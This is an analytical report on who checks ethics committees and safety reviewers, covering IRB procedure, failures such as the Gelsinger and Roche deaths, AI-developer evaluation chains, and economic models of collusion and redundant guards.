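# Who Oversees the Overseers: Ethics Committees, Review Boards and the Bodies That Check Them

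## The problem and the institutions compared

Some organisations do work so dangerous that outsiders will not take their word that they do it carefully. Hospitals try new drugs on patients, laboratories grow lethal viruses, utilities run nuclear reactors, and companies build AI systems whose abilities they discover only by testing. The usual remedy is review by an ethics committee, a safety board, an auditor or a regulator's inspector. But reviewers may be careless, overworked or dependent on the people whose work they judge. Governments and professions have therefore often set up a second body to check the first, with no guarantee that it is any better.

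The starkest version of the problem is the fictional SCP Foundation, a secret organisation that captures and locks away objects, creatures and events that science cannot explain. Contributors to the SCP Wiki, a collaborative writing site, have been building its mock archive since 2008. Thirteen directors, the O5 Council, run the Foundation, which operates outside every jurisdiction with the consent of the major governments. It uses condemned prisoners as disposable test subjects and wipes the memories of witnesses. Dande (2021), in *Secured, Contained, Protected*, a study of the site for the *SFRA Review*, found no power that the Foundation submits to beyond its own founding principles.

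The Foundation also has an Ethics Committee, which the stories describe inconsistently. In the SCP Database Wiki, a fan-written reference work, the Committee reviews and approves certain containment procedures, and most of the organisation considers it a joke. In entertainment.ie's *How many members of the Ethics Committee does it take to change a lightbulb?*, a notice for a stage play about the Committee, the answer is that the Committee "can't change anything". In the SCPOneCanonProject Wiki, also written by fans, the staff are wrong to dismiss the Committee, because its leaders, who hide in plain sight, hold as much power as the Council and apparently have some authority over it. *Security Clearance Levels*, a guide for the site's authors, gives the Council oversight of all operations worldwide and does not mention the Committee. There is no official version, and Dande points out that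 the documents rely on one another even where they contradict one another.

Where the Committee does have real authority, it acts in secret and nobody reviews it. The fiction is useful because real institutions nearly always allow a little publicity or an appeal to a court. TV Tropes' *Even Evil Has Standards / SCP Foundation*, a catalogue of plots, collects some of the results. In one story the Committee condemns the harvesting of a memory-erasing compound as a huge mistake, but by then the Foundation cannot give the compound up without wrecking its own operations. In another the Committee discovers that the Council has been holding the Foundation's Administrator under torture to protect a coup, and has the councillors killed. The Committee's former chairwoman then takes over the Council and, as its leader, refuses when the new head of the Committee asks for access to the procedure that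 started the conflict.

### The old question

The Roman satirist Juvenal asked *quis custodiet ipsos custodes?* ("who will guard the guards themselves?") about husbands who set guards on their wives. The economist Leonid Hurwicz shared the Nobel prize for work on the design of institutions. His prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007), took Juvenal's question as plain pessimism, meaning that the husband can trust neither his wife nor her guards.

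Hurwicz contrasted Juvenal with a passage from Plato's *Republic*, written about five centuries earlier. Socrates says that the guardians, who rule the city, must not drink, because a guardian is the last person who should be too drunk to know where he is. Glaucon agrees and adds that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. (Hurwicz preferred the translation "ridiculous", since the Greek word seems to come from the word for laughter.) On this view, the city's only problem is finding the right guardians.

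Hurwicz thought a glance at the newspapers was enough to show that oversight is not absurd. Leaders and officials need and get a great deal of it, but how effective it is, or can be, remains an open question. One of his examples, a *Wall Street Journal* story from May 1998, involves three layers. Courts appoint guardians to look after people's assets, but some guardians dishonestly run the assets down, and the courts have difficulty supervising them. Watchdog groups and legislative task forces then try to improve the courts.

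### Operators, reviewers and the regress

This report uses four terms to compare these arrangements. The *operator* is the person or organisation whose work is under review. A *first-order reviewer*, such as an ethics committee, an auditor or a safety regulator, reviews the operator's work directly. A *second-order reviewer* reviews first-order reviewers; common examples are accreditors, licensing authorities and audit regulators. A *containment institution* is an operator whose task includes keeping something dangerous from escaping or being misused, such as a high-containment laboratory, a nuclear operator or a developer of frontier AI. An ordinary company that files accounts is not a containment institution, but the comparison includes financial audit because its second-order review is unusually well developed.

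"Order" refers to what a body examines, not its rank or powers, so one agency can be both a first-order and a second-order reviewer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a first-order reviewer when it reviews a company's plan to test a drug on people, and a second-order reviewer when it inspects the ethics committees that approve such trials. When an institution advertises two layers of oversight, the second may examine the first or may only examine the operator again. Two bodies that read the same safety file are both first-order reviewers, and the second adds little if both would miss the same fault for the same reason.

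The *regress of oversight* is the problem that every reviewer added to check another reviewer also needs checking. Hurwicz described first-level guardians, second-level guardians who guard them, and so on, and noted that an infinity of guardians "is not usually available". Fewer guardians are needed if each one guards several others, but he noted that the capacity for guarding may still run out. He did not think the regress was fatal, because voters, for example, can oversee the last official in the chain.

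A written duty to review carefully does not solve the problem either. Hurwicz distinguished the legal game, which has only the moves the rules allow, from the true game, in which people may also make illegal moves if they expect to gain by them. A committee member who signs a form without reading it is making an illegal move in the true game, and the rule against it matters only if somebody is in a position to notice.

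### Four chains

The four chains that follow are American or, in the case of AI, mostly so. Other countries fill the same positions with other bodies.

In a *drug trial*, the operator is the company that sponsors the trial, together with the doctors who run it. An institutional review board (IRB), the American form of research ethics committee, must approve the trial before the first patient enrols and reviews it again while it is under way. The FDA's inspectors check the IRB, as does the Office for Human Research Protections for research with federal money. A private accreditor also examines institutions that apply to it. Inspectors general, Congress with its Government Accountability Office, the courts and, very indirectly, the voters supervise the federal agencies.

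The first reviewer of a university *pathogen laboratory* is usually the institutional biosafety committee (IBC) on its own campus, which reviews work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids and often with dangerous organisms generally. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) writes the guidelines that IBCs apply and keeps a register of the committees. NIH is also the largest public funder of medical research, so this second-order reviewer very often funds the work that the committee reviews. A separate government programme registers and inspects laboratories that handle pathogens on a federal list of "select agents". It is another first-order reviewer, because its job is to check the laboratory, not the committee. The far end of the chain is the same as for drug trials, except that when the work is secret, the public can be cut off from that end.

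The chain for *a company's accounts* is longer and more formal. Management draws up the accounts, and an outside audit firm gives an opinion on whether they present the company's position fairly. In 2002, after the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its budget, which strictly speaking makes the Commission a third-order reviewer. Congress oversees the Commission, and voters elect Congress.

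The chain for *an AI developer* is short. The developer's own safety staff test a model before release, and some companies have a board committee that looks at the results. Outside evaluators, including private organizations and government institutes, also test models, generally by agreement with the developer. A developer may also admit an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company for a period with access to its internal systems and staff. All of these are first-order reviewers. As a rule, no accreditor or licensing authority oversees them as the PCAOB oversees audit firms. Outsiders can judge an evaluator only by its reputation and whatever it has been free to publish. The chain ends with the developer's board or, where a law applies, with regulators, courts and legislators, who can act only on the information that reaches them.

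In nuclear power and civil aviation, a national regulator licenses and inspects operators, and international bodies review the regulator. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends teams of foreign regulators to review a country's nuclear regulator at that country's invitation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities, but neither body can dismiss the officials it criticises.

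### Four jobs

The word "review" covers at least four jobs, and a body that does one well may be useless for another.

*Approving in advance* means judging a plan. An IRB reads the protocol and consent form and decides whether the trial may start. Those documents do not record what the investigators later do, so it is a mistake to assume that approval has the effects of supervision.

*Monitoring* means watching the work while it goes on. Many large drug trials have a data monitoring committee, a small group of specialists who review the results as they accumulate. They can compare patients on the drug with patients on the alternative while the investigators still do not know who is getting which, and can recommend stopping the trial if one group is plainly doing worse.

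*Investigating afterwards* means establishing what happened. The yearly audit largely does this, and so does an accident inquiry. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft and airlines, while a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes. The investigators can therefore find that the regulator was at fault, a finding that a regulator investigating its own approvals would have every reason to avoid. The drawback of this separation is that the Board can only make recommendations.

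Not every reviewer can stop the work it reviews, though people tend to assume so. The FDA can put a trial on hold, and an IRB can suspend or withdraw its approval. An auditor cannot halt a company, but it can resign or refuse to give a clean opinion, and either step may alarm investors enough to have a similar effect. An outside evaluator of an AI model usually has less power than an auditor, unless a contract or a law provides more.

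Second-order reviewers have the same jobs one level up. The PCAOB registers firms before they may audit listed companies, inspects them periodically, investigates failures and can revoke a registration. Oversight of IRBs is weaker at registration. An IRB that reviews drug trials must register with the federal government, but it only has to supply details about itself, and no official has to find it competent before it begins work.

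### The questions to settle

Hurwicz counted an institution as genuinely implemented only when it has the money to run, the information to run and legislation that authorises it. Plenty of reviewers lack at least one of these. For a person who has to set up an arrangement for review, or to judge one that already exists, the choices come in roughly this order:

1. What does the first-order reviewer do with a project when it arrives? Until that is clear, nobody can say what a second reviewer ought to check.
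2. Would a second layer help, or would it miss what the first layer misses?
3. Who appoints the reviewers, and who can remove them?
4. Who pays them, and can the payer take the money elsewhere after an unwelcome finding?
5. What may reviewers see, and may they publish what they find without the operator's consent?
6. How does dangerous work come before a reviewer at all? The most diligent committee cannot judge a project that nobody sends to it.
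7. How could an outsider tell whether the reviewers do their work? Minutes and certificates are easy to produce. An independent repeat of part of the review costs more, and is harder to fake.
8. What would it look like if the reviewers had come to serve the people they review, and who would be placed to see it?
9. What can a finding stop, who has to act on it, and who stands last in the chain?
10. Do the answers hold together? Good pay arrangements are worth little to an auditor who may not see the records, and a licence protects nobody if the authority that issued it never takes one away.

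## How an ethics committee reviews a project

The institutional review board (IRB) is probably the best documented kind of ethics committee. Federal regulations set its procedure, and researchers have spent decades studying and criticizing the results. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), puts the number of IRBs in the United States at about 2,300.

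Congress made these boards compulsory for federally funded research in 1974, after the Tuskegee syphilis study. The US Public Health Service began that study in 1932 and followed hundreds of African American men, some of whom had syphilis. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the Service had still not offered it to the men with syphilis when the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972.

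Tuskegee shows why a researcher's own judgement is not enough. People who have put years into a project want it to go ahead, which makes them poor judges of whether a stranger should bear its risks. They may also know a lot about a disease but very little about the law or how a frightened patient might understand a consent form. A committee should include people with no stake in the project and provide some of the knowledge the researcher lacks.

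Suppose a university hospital wants to use an NIH grant to test a new blood-pressure drug on 200 patients. The trial falls under both FDA's rules for drug research and the Common Rule, the policy on human research that most federal funding agencies share. The two sets of rules are similar, and the account below follows the Common Rule as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). Its approval criteria are still in use. For example, the University of Nevada, Reno's *DHHS Regulations*, a policy page updated in August 2026, applies them to federally funded research, though the university may adapt them for minimal-risk studies that no federal agency funds or regulates.

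### Who sits on the board

An IRB needs at least five members of varied backgrounds (45 CFR 46.107). At least one must have mainly scientific concerns and at least one mainly nonscientific concerns. At least one must have no other affiliation with the institution and no immediate family member who is affiliated with it. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may answer the board's questions about it but may not otherwise take part in the review. The board can invite specialists to help, but they cannot vote. FDA's membership rule also calls for five members of varied backgrounds (eCFR).

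The outside member can read the file, ask awkward questions, argue and vote. The minutes must summarise any disputed issue and how the board resolved it, so an objection should be recorded. But one vote cannot stop a project, and the board can meet without the outside member. A valid meeting requires a majority of the members, including at least one nonscientist, and approval requires a majority of those present. On a board of five, three members are enough for a meeting, and two of them can approve a trial.

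The rule does not prevent one person, such as a retired schoolteacher from the town, from counting as both the outsider and the nonscientist. If she is the only nonscientist on the board, no meeting is valid without her, which gives the outsider more leverage.

Some evidence suggests that a varied membership matters, though it comes from committees that review animal research. Faunalytics' *How Ethics Committees Review Animal Research* summarises a review of 12 studies, in which committees with little diversity of profession or perspective were more likely to reach decisions without much debate. Some committees also took an applicant's credentials or earlier funding as a sign that the study was good. This evidence is suggestive at best, because many of the studies came from the same few researchers and relied on committee members' reports about themselves.

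### From submission to vote

The researcher submits a protocol (the detailed plan of the trial) and a draft consent form. The first decision is how much review the project needs.

Some research is exempt, including research on ordinary classroom methods, many surveys and taste tests of wholesome food. A trial of a new drug is not. Minor changes to approved projects and listed types of minimal-risk research qualify for expedited review, in which the chair or one or more experienced members decide without a meeting. Minimal risk means no more risk than people meet in daily life or in routine examinations. An expedited reviewer can approve a project or ask for changes, but only the full board can refuse it.

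The blood-pressure trial goes to the full board. To approve it, the members must find that it meets every one of these criteria (45 CFR 46.111):

1. The design is sound and exposes patients to no unnecessary risk, and where appropriate it makes use of procedures they would undergo anyway.
2. The risks are reasonable in relation to any benefit to the patients and to the importance of the knowledge.
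3. The selection of patients is fair.
4. The researchers will seek informed consent from each patient or the patient's legal representative.
5. They will document that consent, unless the board has properly waived the paperwork.
6. Where appropriate, the plan provides for monitoring the data to keep patients safe.
7. Where appropriate, it protects privacy and confidentiality.

If some patients are vulnerable to pressure, as children and prisoners are, the board must also see additional safeguards for them.

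For the blood-pressure trial, the members might ask whether patients would have to give up a drug that already works for them, how soon anyone would notice a dangerous drop in blood pressure, and who would then stop the trial.

Under the second criterion, the board weighs only the risks and benefits of the research itself, and it should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. In a trial of an engineered virus, the board would consider the danger to the patients but not what a hostile reader could do with the published results. Biosafety committees cover part of this gap, but the IRB's criteria exist to protect the people in a study. A containment institution that copied them unchanged would have a committee with no instruction to consider everyone else.

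The board can approve the trial, require changes or disapprove it. If it disapproves, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond, but the Common Rule provides no appeal to a higher body. The hospital's officials cannot overrule a refusal, though they may block a trial that the board has approved.

### After approval

The board must review the trial again at least once a year, and more often if the risk is high enough. Under the Common Rule, this duty normally ends when the only work left is analysing data or collecting follow-up results from ordinary care. FDA proposed the same exception for drug trials in 2022, as CenterWatch's *FDA Posts Long-Awaited Proposed Rules for IRBs, Informed Consent* reported.

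Researchers need the board's approval to change the protocol between reviews, unless patients are in immediate danger. The institution must have written procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems that put people at risk and serious or continuing breaches of the rules. These reports go to the board, the institution's officials, the federal funding agency and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP). The Common Rule does not define "prompt".

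The board can suspend or terminate its approval if a trial has caused unexpected serious harm or the researchers are not following the board's requirements. It must promptly report the decision and the reasons for it to the researcher, the institution and the agency.

The board has strong formal powers, but in using them it relies almost entirely on documents that the researcher or the sponsor has written. The records it must keep include research proposals, consent forms, progress reports from investigators and reports of injuries. It must also have a procedure for deciding which projects need verification "from sources other than the investigators". The board may send somebody to watch patients give consent or to watch the research itself, but it could comply with the rule without ever doing so.

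Reviewers can also take much on trust even when they have the application to read. *Authorization of Animal Experiments Is Based on Confidence Rather than Evidence of Scientific Rigor* covers 1,277 applications to the Swiss authorities that license animal experiments. The researchers looked for seven basic precautions against biased results, such as randomisation and blinding. Only about 2% of applications described a statistical analysis plan and 19% stated a primary outcome, with the other five precautions falling in between. Some applicants may have taken precautions they did not write down, but the authorities were still weighing harm to animals against scientific benefit without the information to judge whether the experiment would produce any benefit.

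### Would another committee decide the same way?

Committees that apply the same criteria to the same documents should reach the same verdict reasonably often. Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, tested this on the American committees that review animal experiments. They recruited 50 committees, took three recently reviewed protocols from each, and had a second committee review each of the 150 protocols again.

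The two sets of approval decisions were statistically unrelated. When one committee disapproved a protocol, the other usually approved it. Reviewers also judged that 61% of the protocols were hard to understand, were poorly designed, or did not convincingly justify the type and number of animals.

The second committees knew that their decisions would have no effect, which may have made them more willing to refuse. Disagreement between committees also does not show which one was right. But if one committee's approval does not help predict another's decision, that approval is weak evidence about the protocol.

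No study of human research has quite this design, but multi-site trials produced natural comparisons, because for many years each hospital's board reviewed the same protocol separately. In *Variability among Institutional Review Boards' Decisions within the Context of a Multicenter Trial*, Silverman, Hull and Sugarman (2001) compared 16 boards that had reviewed a trial of ventilator settings for patients with acute lung failure. One board waived informed consent and five allowed consent by telephone. Because these patients were critically ill, it mattered whether a relative had to agree in person.

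*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green et al., 2006) describes how the same low-risk study was reviewed at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. One site exempted the study from review, ten gave it expedited review, 31 sent it to the full board, and one rejected it as too dangerous. Two sites insisted on changes that increased the risk to participants. Local differences could explain some of this variation, but it is hard to see how they would lead one site to exempt the study and another to reject it as too dangerous.

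Such comparisons are becoming rarer because, since January 2020, most federally funded studies at more than one American institution have had to rely on a single board. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) proposed the same for drug trials, but the proposal was still not final in February 2024, according to Ropes & Gray's *Inching Toward Harmonization* (2024). In August 2026 the Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026) listed a "Single IRB Rule" under the heading of final actions and guidance documents, so anyone planning a multi-site drug trial should check whether it now binds them. Using a single board avoids a lot of duplicated work, but it also removes the accidental second opinions that used to expose disagreement, and any error the board makes now affects every site.

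People mainly want to know whether IRBs protect anybody, and consistency is only a proxy for that. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) found 43 empirical studies of American boards. Most covered how boards are organised, how they work and how much they vary, and very little of the research addressed protection. In 2023, GAO reported that neither FDA nor OHRP had assessed how effective IRB reviews are, partly because nobody had a validated measure.

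OHRP then put the question to SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on research with human participants. SACHRP (2023) recommended more inspections, accreditation and training, but conceded that these are proxies for effectiveness. It also asked for grants to study how to measure effectiveness directly.

### Jesse Gelsinger

Two deaths, less than two years apart, show where the procedure can break.

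Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited disorder in which the liver fails to clear ammonia from the blood. Diet and medication kept it under control. In September 1999 he joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania, where doctors infused him with a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the affected gene. The researchers wanted to find a safe dose, in the hope of later treating babies with the fatal form of the disease, and Gelsinger did not stand to benefit. He was in the highest-dose group and died four days after the infusion.

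The university's IRB had approved the trial, and both FDA and an NIH advisory committee on gene transfer had examined it. The worst failures that federal investigators found came after these reviews. Several earlier patients had shown liver toxicity serious enough that the researchers should have stopped and consulted FDA, but they went on to give higher doses. Gelsinger's ammonia level was above the protocol's limit shortly before he received the virus.

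The consent form was also deficient because it did not mention that monkeys had died after high doses of a related virus. The version that the NIH committee reviewed had mentioned the deaths, so comparing the two would have revealed the omission.

In 2005 the university paid more than $500,000 to settle a civil case. The Justice Department alleged that the researchers had misrepresented their clinical findings in reports to FDA, NIH and the review boards. The settlement was not an admission that they had. If the allegation was right, oversight failed in the reporting of harm. The protocol had sensible limits, but the IRB depended on the researchers to tell it when patients reached them.

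### Ellen Roche

In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old technician at Johns Hopkins University's asthma centre, volunteered for a study of how healthy lungs keep their airways open. The volunteers inhaled hexamethonium, a blood-pressure drug that had lost its FDA approval decades earlier. Roche inhaled it on 4 May, developed a cough, and died of lung failure on 2 June.

This time the review itself was poor. The researcher's literature search had missed papers from the 1950s that linked hexamethonium to lung damage. OHRP considered this evidence easy to find and concluded that the board should have obtained it. The board had also approved a consent form that called hexamethonium a medication and did not tell volunteers that the FDA had not approved it for inhalation. More generally, OHRP found that the university's boards had not discussed most new projects individually at their meetings.

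The first volunteer had developed a cough and shortness of breath that lasted about a week, but the researcher did not promptly report this to the board and continued the study. Roche was the third volunteer. That July, OHRP suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins.

These failures need different fixes. At Johns Hopkins, a board member or librarian might have found the old papers in an afternoon. At Pennsylvania, the liver damage had not yet happened when the board met to approve the project, so a more careful review could not have revealed it. To learn about it, the board needed a source of information other than the researchers.

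### Too slow or too lax?

Researchers have long complained that IRBs are slow and defensive, and that they delay useful work by fussing over wording. Green and colleagues counted about 4,680 hours of staff time spent over 19 months solely on getting approvals for their low-risk study. Most of the resubmissions the boards demanded concerned the wording of the consent form.

A better-known case involves a checklist for inserting catheters, which sharply reduced bloodstream infections in Michigan's intensive care units. An IRB at Johns Hopkins had treated the project as exempt. In 2007 OHRP decided that it needed full review, and work stopped until the office allowed it to resume in early 2008. The case gave other boards a reason to be more cautious about granting exemptions.

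The complaint is again a political issue. In June 2026 the US health department launched Operation TrialBlazer, which it estimates could halve the time American clinical trials take. Mondaq's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* discusses the plan in the context of early trials moving to China and notes calls for further IRB reform. But the estimate does not show how much of the delay IRBs cause.

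People who think IRBs are too lax can point to the two deaths, the 61% of animal protocols that reviewers found inadequate, and GAO's 2009 undercover test, in which one commercial board approved a trial of a fictitious device. This evidence is more alarming than a count of staff hours but harder to generalise from, because nobody knows how many bad projects get through for each one that makes the news. The deaths and the undercover test are also old, although GAO's finding that nobody has measured IRBs' effectiveness is recent.

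I think both complaints are often true of the same board. A board can spend weeks correcting a consent form and never search the literature on the drug. Boards have an incentive to work this way, because a death in an approved trial leads to an investigation that names people, while nobody can identify the victims of a treatment that arrives a year late. A board that expects blame will want a complete file. Inspectors may reinforce the habit. SACHRP acknowledges that they tend to focus on what is easy to measure, such as whether enough members attended and whether the consent form has the required elements.

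The studies and the two cases suggest that committees should spend less effort on the wording of low-risk studies and more on independent searches for known dangers and on what happens to the first few participants. Making all reviews stricter or looser would probably not solve the problem.

Some researchers drop or redesign a dangerous project because they know a committee will read the protocol. This is a large benefit of review, but studies of what boards approve cannot capture it because the original versions of those projects never reach a board.

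## Deciding whether a second layer of review will help

After a committee lets something dangerous through, somebody usually proposes adding a second body. The new body could review the same projects again, which helps if it catches what the committee missed. Or it could examine the committee itself, which helps if the members become more careful or more honest. Economists have mostly studied the second option, because it begins the regress in which each overseer needs another overseer.

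### Can guards guard one another?

Hurwicz described a way to stop the regress with three guards. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Guard 1 also watches guard 3, so there is no need for a fourth guard. Hurwicz offered this only as a special case. It works if watching people is enough to make them truthful, which Juvenal doubted. The criminologist John Braithwaite has proposed a circle of guardians for real regulators.

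Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that the circle looks vulnerable to collusion, partly because each guard has indirect control over his own watcher. For example, if guard 2 catches guard 1 stealing, guard 1 can offer to ignore guard 3's laziness if guard 3 ignores guard 2's silence. Strulovici does not prove this objection. His theorem is about a chain in which each monitor is checked by a new one, so nobody has to judge the person who judges him.

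The chain starts with a person who may commit a crime. An inspector can investigate him at some cost or do nothing. If she accuses him, she collects a reward and he pays a fine. Another inspector then checks, for a reward of her own, whether the accusation was backed by proof, and the chain continues this way without end. Everyone in the model cares only about expected gains and costs, investigations sometimes fail to find the truth, and any two neighbours in the chain can make a secret deal.

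Suppose the fine for the crime is $100 and the reward for exposing it is $60. An inspector who finds proof can sell her silence for anything between those amounts, and both sides gain. To rule out the bribe, the reward has to be at least as large as the fine. (It must also cover the risk that somebody falsely accuses the inspector, which this example ignores.)

But a reward of $100 tempts the inspector to accuse people without investigating them. Suppose a second inspector always investigates the first, and finds proof of a baseless accusation 80% of the time. The fine for making one must then be at least $125, because 80% of $125 is $100. The second inspector's reward must also be at least $125, or she will take a bribe, and the fine that keeps her honest must rise to about $156. By the eleventh inspector, the reward must be over $900.

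Inspectors who sometimes accuse blindly can slow this escalation, but Strulovici proves that it never stops. If detection is imperfect and rewards are capped at any level, no inspector investigates truthfully. A short chain also fails, because nobody checks the last inspector, who can accuse people at no risk. Her accusations therefore carry no information, so the inspector before her has no reason to be honest, and the same is true of each earlier inspector in turn.

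The result depends on assuming that nobody has a conscience, and Strulovici reads it as a sign of how much institutions need ethical behaviour. Hurwicz had already argued that some people, whom he called "intervenors", have both the standing and the inclination to discourage misconduct below them, and he gave certain judges as an example. One inspector who would investigate honestly without a reward could end the escalation, because nobody would have to oversee her. So who occupies the last position in a chain may matter more than how many positions it has.

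### What a reviewer and an operator can hide

Such a bargain needs at least three people. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, called them the principal, who wants the truth; the supervisor, who can observe it; and the agent, whose work the supervisor inspects. In his example, a production engineer samples a worker's output and reports the number of faulty pieces to someone higher up, such as the factory's owner, who cannot see the faults.

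If the owner can see every payment between the two men, she can easily solve the problem by giving the engineer fixed pay, so that he has no reason to lie, and reducing the worker's pay for each reported fault. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, both gain when the engineer reports too few faults and they split the money this saves the worker. In the extreme case, the engineer's reports become worthless and the owner would do better not to hire him. She can regain some control by tying his pay to a result she can observe that depends on quality, such as the number of pieces customers return.

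Tirole expected most hidden rewards to be something other than money. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of French public bodies, in which foremen usually sided with their workers and gave little reliable information about them. Research committee members have similar favours to trade when the colleagues they are judging will soon judge their projects. Long relationships make these bargains easier to keep, and Tirole suggested that this is why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts.

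The parties can also collude before any inspection. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cases where the agent pays the supervisor not to look. This may be harder for an outsider to discover, because nobody has suppressed a finding. An accreditor who compares a committee's reports with its files will find that they match.

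### Knowing the answer in advance

Fixed pay keeps Tirole's engineer honest because he learns about the faults without any effort, but most reviewers have to work for what they learn. Rahman's *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010) gives the example of a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to count the till every night and report any mismatch with the bills. If Ann pays a bonus for one result, whether a mismatch or a match, Bob reports that result without counting. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but it also gives him no reason to count.

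Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to find out which answer will earn his wage.

The size of the payments matters too. If Ann takes money one night in ten, Bob could report a clean till every night and be right nine times out of ten. In Rahman's formal model, the payment for a correct report is therefore larger when the result reported is rarer. Suppose Bob needs $1 to make counting worth the effort. Ann could offer $10 for correctly reporting a mismatch and $1.11 for correctly reporting none. If Bob gives the same answer every night, he averages $1 with either answer. If he counts, he averages $2, or $1 after subtracting the effort. Slightly larger payments would make counting the better choice. But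 the rarer the planted shortages are, the more Ann has to pay for each one Bob finds.

Ann doesn't need a second monitor because she already knows what an honest count would show. Real institutions use the same idea in covert tests, as when GAO sent review boards a fictitious medical device.

Rahman concedes that his contract is vulnerable to collusion, since anyone who knows about the planted fault could tip off the monitor. His model also assumes that the principal will keep her promises. The person who runs such tests has to want to hear about faults, because a laboratory director who would rather not hear about them will not plant any.

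### A worked example

Suppose a committee reviews 1,000 proposals in a year, and 50 of them are dangerous. It stops 80% of the dangerous ones, so 10 go ahead. These figures are invented, because nobody has good measurements of how many dangerous projects real committees stop. The benefit of a second review depends on how many of those 10 it catches.

| Arrangement | Dangerous proposals the committee misses | Share of those the second body catches | Dangerous proposals that go ahead |
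|---|---|---|---|
| Committee alone | 10 | none | 10 |
| Second body whose errors are independent | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| Second body with the same file and blind spots | 10 | 20% | 8 |
| Same file and blind spots, and the committee relaxes to 60% | 20 | 20% | 16 |

In the last row, two reviews are worse than one because the committee relies on the second body and becomes less careful, and the second body cannot compensate for this.

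A second body that shares the committee's blind spots can be just as competent as the committee. Working alone, it might also stop 40 of the 50 dangerous proposals. But it catches only two of the 10 that the committee missed, because whatever misled the committee usually misleads it too.

The table also shows how much worse the committee's reviewing can get before the second body stops helping. If the second body is independent, the committee could stop reviewing altogether and 10 dangerous proposals would go ahead, the same number as without the second body. If the second body shares the committee's blind spots, the benefit disappears once the committee's catch rate falls from 80% to 75%. In general, if the second body catches a share *s* of the dangerous proposals that reach it, the extra layer helps only if the committee's misses grow by a factor of less than 1/(1 − *s*).

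The other 950 proposals are harmless. If the committee passes them all and the second body wrongly stops 5%, about 48 good projects are lost each year. That loss may be acceptable for stopping eight dangerous projects, but it is a lot to lose for stopping only two.

An inspector who never reads a proposal can also reduce the number of dangerous proposals that go ahead, by improving how the committee works. If inspections raise the share of dangerous proposals the committee stops from 80% to 90%, five go ahead instead of 10, which is fewer than with a second reader who has the same blind spots as the committee. The number stays at 10 if inspections improve only the minutes.

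In this example, "independent" means only that the two committees' mistakes are unrelated. If both committees could recognise most bad protocols, their decisions would still agree more often than chance. Plous and Herzog found that pairs of animal research committees made statistically unrelated decisions, which suggests that at least one committee in a pair was not responding to the quality of the protocol at all.

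### How extra guards can reduce security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could backfire and gave three reasons that also apply to reviewers.

One risk of adding a second layer is common-mode error, where a single cause defeats several safeguards together or an added safeguard introduces a new way to fail. Institutional Investor recounts Sagan's comparison with aircraft engines. Two more engines make it less likely that all of them will stop, but either could explode and bring down the plane. Similarly, a larger guard force is more likely to include an infiltrator. Reviewers of dangerous research pose this risk too, since each additional person who reads a protocol for making a virus more transmissible could leak it.

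Sagan also pointed to social shirking. Unlike engine parts, guards know about each other, so each may leave the work to the rest. A committee can approve a doubtful project without careful review because another body will look at it later, and that body can do the same because the committee has already approved it.

His remaining reason is overcompensation, which means that people who feel better protected take bigger risks. A laboratory director might hesitate to run an experiment that one committee has approved, but run it readily if two have.

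Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and kept adding guards to it. The results supported Sagan on common-mode error and shirking, but not on overcompensation. A simulation can show that an effect follows from certain assumptions, but not how strong the effect is in a real organisation.

That is also the main point of *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply to Sagan. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards otherwise fail independently, two guards are 84% effective, three are about 83% effective, five are 56% effective, and six are 0% effective.

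Bunn showed how much this depends on the form of the assumption. If each additional guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the force's effectiveness peaks at about 92% and then declines slowly without collapsing. If the reduction is 5%, effectiveness climbs to nearly 100% and stays there for any plausible number of guards. Bunn noted that no public data showed which assumption was right, and wanted to test them with mock attacks on real facilities. The second guard, the counterpart of a second layer of review, improves security even in Sagan's own illustration, and only later additions reduce it.

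Extra guards may also make their colleagues more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn thought a stronger force would be more likely to stay and fight. A reviewer who doubts a powerful scientist's project may likewise be more willing to object if she expects another body to support her.

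But Bunn also identified dangers that Sagan had not mentioned. A facility that expands its guard force in a hurry may lower hiring standards, cut training or make existing guards work longer hours. Interviews suggested that all of this happened at some American plants after 2001. Research review could have the same difficulty, because few people understand a specialised experiment well enough to judge it, and a new body may have to recruit from the same small group as the committee.

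### Layers that fail for different reasons

Sagan's argument concerns guards who all do the same job. A defender of layered review would answer that the layers should have different information and incentives, so the same cause is unlikely to defeat both.

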